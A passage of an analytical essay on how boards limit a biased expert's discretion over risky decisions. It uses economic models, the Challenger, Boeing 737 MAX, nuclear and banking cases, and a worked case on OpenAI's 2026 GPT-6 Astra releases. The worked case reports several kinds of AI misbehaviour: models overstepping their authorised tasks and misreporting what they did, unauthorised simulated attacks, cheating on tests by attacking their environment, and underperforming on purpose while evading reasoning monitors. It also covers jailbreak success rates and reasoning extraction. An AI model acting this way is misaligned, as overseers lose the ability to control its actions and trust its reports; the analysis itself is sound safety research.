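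In their simplest example, the right date θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2, and the loss is the square of the gap between the actual and right dates. Suppose a board is deciding when to release a model, and its cautious safety officer wants to act 1/8 later than the right date. The board can keep the decision and ask her every day whether the time has come. She says no until θ + 1/8 and then says yes. The board then knows that the right date has passed, so its best choice is to act immediately, and she has no reason to mislead it. The board also sets a deadline of 1⅞, when it acts whatever she says.

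The board's expected loss is 0.0130, the value the formula b² − 4b³/3 from the running example gives for b = 1/8. Without making any commitment, the board does as well as if it had committed in advance to the best possible limit.

Now suppose she wants to act 1/8 too early. Because the board can still wait after she says yes, it is tempted to overrule her, as the opening section describes, and it can't take her advice at face value. If she can send only one message, at the start, the most she can credibly say is which of two ranges the date falls in, and the board's expected loss is 0.0365. In their main model, Grenadier and colleagues find that sending repeated messages does no better than sending one when the delegate wants to act too early.

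| Arrangement, when the officer wants to act 1/8 too early | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The board decides, after one message from her | 0.0365 |
| She decides whenever she likes | 0.0156 |
| The board keeps authority until 1⅛, then she decides | 0.0130 |

So a cautious officer needs only a deadline, while an officer who leans towards risk needs a date before which she can't act and a board that keeps its promise not to interfere after that date.

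When the decision is to withdraw a product, an officer who leans towards risk wants to act late. Grenadier and colleagues find the same pattern for decisions of this kind, and give the example of a plant manager who delays a closure because he doesn't want to move. The board then gets an honest but late warning. A delay of 1/8 matters little under squared errors, but under a steep loss or a cliff the warning may come after the damage. For withdrawals, the board should fix some triggers in advance that don't depend on the officer's recommendation.

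Outside information also helps. If the board might independently learn what a delegate knows at any time, a delegate who favours delay gains less by withholding it, so he reports it sooner. An independent evaluator is therefore useful even in months when it finds nothing.

The delegate may also learn by trying. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo 2016) studies an experiment that yields successes at either a high or a low rate. The delegate cares more about successes than the principal does, so he wants to continue for longer, and only he knows how promising the experiment seemed at the start. The best rule requires him to stop when a belief calculated from the results falls to a cutoff. Delegates who started out pessimistic have complete freedom under this rule and experiment too much, while the most optimistic delegates have to stop too soon.

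Guo describes the rule as a sliding deadline. Suppose a promising line of research produces a success every 5 months on average, and a poor line produces one every 20 months. The principal initially thinks the line is equally likely to be promising or poor, and wants to stop when the chance that it is promising falls to one third. Without any success, that happens after 4.6 months, and each success extends the deadline by 9.2 months.

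Grenadier and colleagues note that the principal never wants to abandon this rule midway, but would want to if the delegate preferred less experimentation than she did. Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, consider a biased delegate who starts with the same information as the principal and learns in private. The principal must then weigh how much the delegate learns against how quickly the decision reflects it.

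In Guo's model, permission expires unless something good happens, because a period without news is a bad sign. When the risk is a rare disaster, a period without news is a mildly good sign, so permission would widen automatically over time. A board can still follow Guo's pattern by granting each extension only after a positive finding, such as a clean result from a demanding test.

### How fast a dangerous technology should spread

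*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the timing problem a regulator faces across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

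As time passes without a disaster, society lowers its estimate of the danger, and it becomes worthwhile for more sectors to switch. Sectors with the smallest potential damage should go first. Adoption starts slowly and typically accelerates, because it should spread quickly only once society is fairly sure there will be no disaster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average and causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. Solving their formula with the same numbers gives the intermediate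 dates.

| | Growth advantage of 0.6 points | Growth advantage of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Every sector has adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| Chance of disaster when the last sector adopts | 2.8% | 1.3% |

A technology that improves faster should begin to be adopted sooner but reach full adoption later. The damage it could do grows with its abilities, so adoption in the most exposed sectors requires more reassurance. Most of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years sacrifices relatively little. When the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies wider adoption.

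Private firms switch to a new technology too soon if they bear only part of the damage, and they may switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax delays everyone but can't change the order. They propose a sandbox that lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that if firms bear less than the full damage, some rule of this kind is always better than leaving them alone.

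The forty and sixty years depend on an assumption that favours waiting, which is that the disaster arrives, and society learns, at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But if only use reveals the danger, a society that waits learns nothing and gets the value in the right-hand column of the first table. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning and might also increase the risk, and leave both to later work. They add that nobody knows the parameter values with any confidence, so their dates only illustrate the argument.

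### Classifying the steps

A board can start by listing the steps the officer could take and asking how much of each the company could later undo. The forum post on option value treats reversibility as a matter of degree and separates two questions: whether the effects would fade if the company stopped, and whether the company could undo them if it tried.

| Step | What the company can take back | What it can't |
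|---|---|---|
| Offering the model on its own servers | Access, often within hours | Harm already done, and anything users have learned or copied |
| Letting agents act on outside systems | Their permissions | Data they have copied or deleted |
| Giving a partner a copy under contract | The legal right to use it | Certainty that no other copy exists |
| Building the model into schools or public services | The service itself | Habits and staffing that now depend on it |
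| Publishing the weights | Nothing | Every copy |

Hosted access to a model is much easier to reverse than publishing its weights, but it can become harder to reverse as people come to rely on it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. A board that classified hosted access as reversible at launch should reassess that classification once hospitals or power companies depend on the model.

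The ordinary cap, calculated from the loss function and the officer's lean, is enough for steps that the company can reverse quickly. For the last step in the table, and any other that is largely irreversible, the board should add a condition that must be met before the officer has any discretion. The condition guards against acting too soon, so it can lapse once the evidence is in. If the officer leans towards caution, the board should also set a date for reviewing the decision, so that a delay doesn't become a permanent refusal.

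### What evidence should loosen a limit

A record without disasters is the easiest evidence to collect and usually the weakest. The next table starts from a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous and assumes that a dangerous model has about a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster each year.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One quiet year | 19.2% |
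| Ten quiet years | 13.2% |
| One clean result from a test that catches 70 per cent of dangerous models | 7.0% |
| Two clean results from independent tests of that kind | 2.2% |

One clean result from such a test provides as much evidence as 24 years without an incident. A second clean result adds as much only if the two tests can fail for different reasons, and two teams that use the same method will probably miss the same problems.

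Years without a disaster are even weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests. If a dangerous model would cause a disaster only once in a hundred years, ten quiet years lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to 18.4 per cent, and the board has no record that would show which rate applies. If few people had access to the model, the danger had little opportunity to appear. One model's record is also weak evidence about a successor with new abilities, and the board is usually deciding about the successor.

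A period without incidents is good evidence about harms that appear quickly. If a dangerous model would produce visible misuse in half of all months, three months of wide hosted use without any would cut the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. A period of hosted access can therefore justify relaxing the limits on fraud or harassment while leaving those on biological weapons unchanged.

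The board should write down in advance which test results would loosen each limit, and how likely a dangerous model would be to pass. Otherwise an officer could choose an easy test to speed up publication, or keep asking for more tests to delay it. Vague limits can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

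Each officer should also pass the written record to the next. The record should state the current estimate of the danger, the tests and quiet periods it is based on, and what would change it. A new officer who disagrees with the estimate should have to say which evidence she interprets differently, because successors in Guillouet and Martimort's model make mistakes by starting again from their own first impressions.

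## What happened when experts held discretion over disasters

Other hazardous fields have used similar limits. Operators of US nuclear plants may depart from their licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public. Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At NASA, one manager could lift a restriction on launching the space shuttle. A 1991 law barred US bank supervisors from waiting while a bank's capital ran down.

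These records test some of the theory's predictions, but only weakly. Three of the four are well known because they ended badly. When an expert uses discretion to prevent a disaster, there is usually no inquiry and often no public record. Suppose 1,000 organisations give their experts discretion and each has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, while 100 others follow fixed rules and each has a 2 per cent chance. On average, there would be ten disasters under discretion and two under fixed rules, even though each organisation's risk is half as high under discretion. The records are more useful for showing how a particular limit failed and what people could have noticed in time. The calculations are original unless otherwise attributed.

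### Nuclear power: freedom in the direction of safety

A US nuclear plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which are detailed conditions on how operators must run the reactor. They limit risk in situations their writers foresaw, but following them in an unforeseen accident might make things worse. For example, a specification might require a cooling line to stay open even if the line has cracked and closing it is the only way to stop the leak.

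*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 in July 1982 to propose letting plants depart from their licences in an emergency. The action would have to be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. The rule is now section 50.54(x) of the federal reactor regulations. A departure needs approval from at least a licensed senior operator, so the people in the control room don't have to wait for headquarters or the NRC.

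The permission lets operators shut the reactor down, but not keep it running. A plant's owner loses money whenever the reactor is off, so any bias it has is probably towards running. Operators therefore have the most freedom where the company has the least reason to abuse it. The rule limits how much risk operators may take but not how cautious they may be, as earlier sections recommended for dangers that may be worse than anyone expected.

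In a real emergency, the options can't always be ranked from cautious to risky. An operator might have to release some radioactive steam now to keep the containment building from bursting later. The operator has to judge whether that is safer, and the NRC can review the decision only afterwards. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, plants generally have to report any operation that their technical specifications prohibit. A separate rule also allows departures in a national security emergency. The argument for letting operators depart only toward caution doesn't apply to that rule, because national security may require a plant to take more risk.

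Nobody appears to have published how often operators have used 50.54(x) or how those emergencies ended, though someone could probably work this out from the plants' reports. The NRC published *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* in 2008, 26 years after the vote, which suggests that some plants were still unsure what the rule required. The rule is therefore evidence that regulators who knew a severe hazard well chose this kind of limit, but not that the limit worked.

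### Aviation: inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The FAA has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer knows the design far better than the agency does, so the FAA delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. According to a House of Representatives committee quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, these *authorised representatives* at Boeing had special permission to represent the FAA's interests and to confirm on its behalf that systems and designs met its requirements.

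The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that production pressure on Boeing's employees had jeopardised safety, that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about MCAS, and that the authorised representatives had inherent conflicts of interest. Boeing paid the representatives who were supposed to check it, which probably biased them towards approval.

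Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately. Boeing also withheld information about a fault that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond to within four seconds. No rule required the company to share this information, and the committee's investigators argued that one should.

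The FAA's managers didn't correct for this bias. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's engineering and lack of transparency.

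Under the theory, a delegate who depends on the people she checks should have much less discretion. Suppose an inspector leans towards risk by 0.1 because she is confident in the design, and by another 0.1 because the firm she inspects employs her. With the steep loss and k = 10, the second 0.1 lowers her best cap from 0.85 to 0.46 and cuts her discretion from 75 to 26 per cent. An agency that gives her as much discretion as an independent inspector makes a large mistake, even if she is honest and her dependence affects her only slightly.

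The 2016 episode suggests a further problem. If a representative raises an objection only with her employer, and the employer can set it aside, she can't hold back an approval. In practice, this puts an unwritten limit on how cautious she can be. Tighter restrictions on what she may approve wouldn't remove that limit. A direct line to the FAA might, as long as her employer couldn't punish her for using it.

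The committee's account has three weaknesses as evidence. The majority party's staff wrote the final report, so it isn't neutral. It also can't show that FAA employees would have caught the problem if they had done all the checking themselves. FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, so moving the work in-house might not have been enough. Third, there was no similar inquiry into the delegated approvals that turned out well.

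### Spaceflight: a limit that one manager could lift

Each of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of segments joined end to end, with pairs of rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Under NASA's rules, a part was "Criticality 1" if it had no backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle, and it could fly only with a waiver. NASA put the shuttle's booster joints in this class in December 1982, because tests had shown that the second O-ring might not seal if the first one failed. It approved a waiver for them in March 1983, a week before a launch. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, interviews with two officials indicated that NASA had approved the waiver so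 that the flight could go ahead. The manager who signed it denied any connection to the launch.

Hot gas then began to damage the rings more often. Before launch, engineers tested each joint by forcing air through it, and higher test pressures left more holes in the putty that protected the rings. As engineers raised the pressure, the share of flights with damage to the booster's nozzle joint rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. In 1984 the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5 per cent. A later test put the tolerable loss at 0.125 inches.

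In June 1985, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first of its two sealing rings had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of that ring and had also eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a *launch constraint*, a restriction that applied to every later flight until engineers solved the problem or showed that it wouldn't recur. He waived it for each of the next six flights. Five of the six shuttles came back with signs that hot gas had reached a seal.

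Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint himself and could lift it. According to the commission, NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to the second-highest level of shuttle management, but neither that level nor the one above it knew about the constraint or the waivers. As with the exceptions described earlier, a waiver can filter out weak cases only if it is difficult to use, and these hardly burdened Mulloy. The commission concluded that NASA had no system that made every level of management consider constraints and waivers.

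Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the practice to "Russian roulette" because each safe return made people more willing to fly again. The safe returns were weak evidence that the design was safe. Even if it destroyed the shuttle on one flight in 25, there would be a 78 per cent chance of six safe returns in a row.

Another problem was that the constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in one of the field joints between the booster's segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, NASA should at least have suspected it for the other.

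By the time of the last launch, the constraint had disappeared from the tracking system. Marshall had asked Thiokol to propose closing old problems. When the chairman asked a Thiokol engineer why he would close one that nobody had fixed, the engineer answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake, but because of it nobody raised the constraint in the final review.

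On the night before the launch, the forecast was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature on any earlier flight. One senior Marshall official said he was "appalled" by the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, told their vice-president of engineering to put on his "management hat", and then recommended launching. The vice-president later testified that they had been trying to prove the motor would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready. The commission found that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". As at Boeing, the people giving the safety advice depended on those who wanted to go ahead.

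The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern in their temperatures. Data already available for all the flights showed three incidents of damage in 20 flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The commission that investigated the accident chose the dividing line afterwards, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it was, but it would still have been a good reason to wait.

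Broken rules explain only part of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan initially suspected they were to blame and examined the three most controversial violations, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that her explanation ended up challenging some of the conclusions she had set out to confirm. She became known for the idea of the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept a fault as normal while following their organisation's procedures. Mulloy's waivers partly fit this idea. He had the authority to grant them, but the failure to report the constraint upwards broke NASA's rules. Every Criticality 1 part needed a waiver before the shuttle could fly, and with exceptions that common, one more didn't alarm anyone.

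### Banking: a trigger that came too late

In 1991, Congress replaced bank supervisors' discretion with a rigid rule. Until then, supervisors could decide when to act against a weak bank, and they often preferred to cooperate with its managers. In *Bank Supervision*, the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. The supervisors erred towards risk by tolerating unsafe banks for too long.

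The auditors asked for tripwires that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. They had noticed that a bank's *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurers lose anything, usually fell only after other problems had appeared. Congress still based the main tripwire in its 1991 law on capital.

The law's *prompt corrective action* rules place each bank in one of five categories and require harsher measures as its capital falls. A bank with total capital below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets must produce a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, the most solid kind of capital, falls to 2 per cent of total assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. The rules limit how much risk a supervisor may tolerate but let the supervisor act earlier.

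Few banks failed in the years of steady growth that followed, so the rules had no serious test until the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked 569 banks that fell below the capital standards between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed, each with a loss to the deposit insurance fund | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
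| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open, with enough capital and off the problem list | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the rules. Losses from these banks, relative to their assets, were about the same as losses from those that had gone through the process. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the rules did so within two quarters.

A strict rule is weaker when the signal that triggers it comes late. Suppose a bank is losing capital equal to 1 per cent of its assets each quarter, and its accounts show each loss two quarters late. When the accounts show capital of 2 per cent and the order to close arrives, the bank has none left. If regulators then take the full 90 days the rule allows, they will have obeyed it exactly, but the bank will have a shortfall of 1 per cent of its assets, which the insurance fund has to cover.

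Regulators had other signs of trouble. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. GAO found that measures of asset quality, such as the share of loans in trouble, and of liquidity (how easily a bank could raise cash) were important predictors of failure. These measures also did better at identifying the banks that failed without triggering the rules. In many cases, however, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days, and the rules did not limit their discretion until they were triggered.

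Regulators defended the rules, telling the auditors that the process was not designed for a collapse as sudden as that of 2008. American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* quotes Patrick Parkinson, the Federal Reserve's head of banking supervision, who conceded that the rules did not prevent losses to the fund but thought they still helped regulators close failing banks consistently and on time. The rules may partly explain why 46 banks dissolved at little or no cost, and nobody knows how many banks raised capital early to avoid the process.

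The comparison with the earlier period is also uncertain. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies that found a higher average loss rate on failed banks after the reform than before it. But the later failures came in a severe crisis, so the difference may reflect the crisis more than the rules. Without the rules, supervisors might have waited even longer.

The same article proposes replacing the capital ratios with a measure based on loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed agreed that the rules should change. An extra trigger may be harder to implement, and an earlier one will also catch some banks that would have recovered. The record is good evidence against relying on a single late measure, but it doesn't show that supervisors would have done better with full discretion, because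 they already had plenty of freedom to act sooner and often didn't use it.

### Signs of a badly set limit

In each of the three cases that ended badly, people inside the organisation could have seen signs that the limit wasn't working. Investigators looked for these signs after the event, and many organisations that never have a disaster probably show some of them too. A board should treat them as reasons to check the limit, not as predictions of an accident.

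The clearest sign is repeated use of the same exception. In the earlier example of a costly exception, the officer invoked it in 22.5 per cent of states, so if uses were independent, six in a row would happen only about once in 7,700 sets of six. Mulloy's waivers weren't independent, because they all concerned the same unsolved problem. By the second or third waiver, NASA had in effect adopted a looser limit that nobody had decided on. A board could avoid this by letting the officer use an exception once, after which the directors must either change the limit or enforce it.

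Choices that cluster at the limit are harder to interpret, because the theory predicts some clustering even when the limit is right. For an officer with a lean of 0.2, the best caps worked out earlier bind 40 per cent of the time under squared errors and 74 per cent under the steep loss. The important sign is the officer reaching the cap more often than the board expected when it set the limit.

If the board believes the officer's lean is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, it should see her at the cap 20 per cent of the time. If the share turns out to be 30 per cent, her lean may be 0.2, or the right level may be high more often than the board thought. The board would need about 85 decisions before the typical sampling error in that share fell to 5 percentage points, half the gap between the two figures, and few boards will have that many. The margin between predicted damage and the tested limit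 can be a quicker guide. In 1984, NASA's managers could see that they were accepting a predicted erosion of 0.090 inches against a tested limit of 0.095.

A related warning sign is a limit that moves after every bad result. Gas was supposed to erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. When one ring lost almost twice as much, NASA blamed the test pressure and kept flying. Before a trial, the board can write down which result would show that its analysis was wrong and what it would do in that case.

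Overruled dissent is weaker evidence of a bad decision than it seems, because managers routinely overrule engineers and are often right. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, told the commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. His case was different because he had to prove the launch unsafe, and the officials with the final say never heard his objection. The committee that investigated Boeing found a similar failure to pass on a representative's concerns. A board can ask for every formal safety objection in its original wording, including those managers have rejected, and check how many turned out to be right.

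The last sign is a gap between the measure in the rule and everything else the experts are watching. Bank supervisors had put hundreds of banks on watch lists while the banks' capital still looked adequate. In a later review of past crises, GAO found that regulators had often identified weak management before capital began to fall, but weren't always effective in getting banks to fix it. Designers can test a trigger by checking how long before each past failure it would have gone off. Of the 295 banks that failed between 2006 and September 2010, 25 never set off the trigger.

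## Worked case: releasing a frontier AI model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its own tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them with little human help. Most customers got a version that refuses such work, and only a small group of testers got the full abilities. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Enough is public about both decisions to apply the earlier sections' steps to them. The worked figures are again original calculations.

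### Who advised, who decided and who could overrule

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

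The board is the principal and the chief executive is the delegate. The people who understand the tests best made the decision in the running example, but here they only advise. Under the framework, they can't delay a decision by withholding their view, because the chief executive can decide without them. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. This makes the group dependent on the people it is supposed to check, as Boeing's authorised representatives were.

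The framework has two danger levels. A *High* model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and needs safeguards before release. A *Critical* model creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development too. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### From the first warning to the release

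OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

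That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The model was on sale two days later. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced functions to more defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

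The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of the work on Astra. It may not have broken the rule, because until 1 September it had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. But it published its requirements for such a model in the same announcement as its finding that Astra met them, so nobody outside the company had a chance to question the requirements before OpenAI applied them.

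### The steps applied to Astra

In this table, "unknown" means that OpenAI didn't disclose the answer in its main announcements.

| Step | Entry for GPT-6 Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Action scale, who gets access | Isolated testing, restricted internal use, a few outside testers, all customers | Documented |
| Action scale, which functions | Advanced hacking functions on or off | Documented |
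| What the safety body knew | The framework gives it full reports on abilities and safeguards | Documented |
| What the board knew | Whether its committee asked for those reports | Unknown |
| Lean of the chief executive | Towards risk, because of revenue and rivals | Inferred |
| Lean of the advisory group | Slightly towards risk, because leadership appoints it | Inferred |
| Lean of the board | No evidence in either direction | Unknown |
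| Feared kind of loss | Immediate or impossible to repair | Documented |
| Where the edge lies | How much access would lead to such a loss | Unknown |
| Steps that could not be undone | Letting customers collect answers that could train other models | Documented |
| Advice on the release | What the advisory group recommended | Unknown |
| Implied cap | General access without advanced hacking functions | Inferred |
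| Freedom to stop a running task | Staff should pause activity if they can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | Documented |
| Freedom to stop a release | None for the advisory group; the board may reverse the decision | Documented |

The advisory group's lean also comes from its role under the framework, which is to recommend further measures that disrupt the company's plans as little as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That is sensible for a routine product, but it means looking for the smallest sufficient precaution, which is the easiest to misjudge.

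The framework's criteria define the feared loss. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or irreparable. Models rated High fit the steep loss, because they make existing crimes easier and more frequent. Models rated Critical fit the cliff, and nobody knows where its edge is.

Hosted access to a model is not fully reversible, because of *distillation*, in which someone trains a second model on the answers of the first. The copy needn't have the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. They succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts against Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2 per cent against its successor in November. The improvement does nothing about any reasoning extracted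 before then, and whether anyone extracted any is not public.

### A limit on two things at once

OpenAI gave many people a restricted model and a few people an unrestricted one. This resembles the limit on a total discussed earlier, under which a decision-maker may go further on one part of a decision only by holding back on another. It is a reasonable way to get most of the benefit while avoiding the most dangerous combination, in which everyone has every function.

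General access without hacking functions works only if those functions stay off. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers that block dangerous answers and staff who ban accounts, among other safeguards, so the real figure should be lower. But a persistent user would still have a small chance of getting access to hacking functions, so the board should place this option higher on the scale than its name suggests.

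### What the experts could see

OpenAI's staff knew more about Astra than the directors did, but their tests didn't settle how the model would behave. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But in a different test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks on software suppliers without authorisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

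Both results can be right, because a model may behave safely in one situation and not in another. A board that saw only the first result would have thought Astra much safer than its predecessor. On 9 September OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

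OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the company's monitors had become less effective. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating material than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors missed it. Astra was following instructions in that test, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break rules overall. Still, the safety staff may read θ less accurately with each new model, and the earlier calculations show that an officer who reads θ less accurately should have a lower cap.

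### What the cap implies about trust

A cap also shows roughly what someone would have to believe to choose it. We can place five options at equal distances on the scale: internal use at 0, every function for a few testers at 0.25, general access without the hacking functions at 0.5, general access plus the hacking functions for a wider group of defenders at 0.75, and everything for everyone at 1. OpenAI stopped at 0.5. The next table gives the lean that makes 0.5 the best cap if all states are equally likely.

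| Loss function | Lean that makes 0.5 the best cap | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 0% |
| Steep, k = 5 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Steep, k = 10 | 0.19 | 31% |

Someone who thought the two kinds of error equally bad would set the limit at 0.5 only if the delegate were not worth consulting. With a steep loss, even a moderate lean in the delegate would explain the same limit. A steep loss also fits OpenAI's own description of the harm. However, the numbers depend on how the release options are spaced on the scale, which is arbitrary. If general access without hacking functions is placed at 0.7, the implied lean at k = 5 falls to 0.2.

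Directors could do this exercise before a release, each placing the options on the scale privately. If they disagree more about the spacing of the options than about the officer, they should discuss what each option would do before discussing how far to trust her.

### The cancelled version and its successor

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short of the company's standard on both counts, but OpenAI has not published that standard. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report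 didn't identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

According to Jain, models tend to give up when a task gets hard, and training them to be more persistent can also make them more willing to overstep. The engineers therefore face a smaller version of the board's problem, because they want models to persist without overstepping.

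The cancellation is some evidence against a strong bias towards risk, since it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. It would be stronger evidence if customers hadn't minded the fault. But an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to cancel. A board learns most about a decision-maker's bias from decisions where commercial interests and safety conflict.

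In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it had by then resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new model ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts on recent browser flaws, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits on hacking help and acknowledged that this obstructs some legitimate research. The tightening is consistent with the theory, in which the right level of access falls if models become more dangerous while the loss function stays the same.

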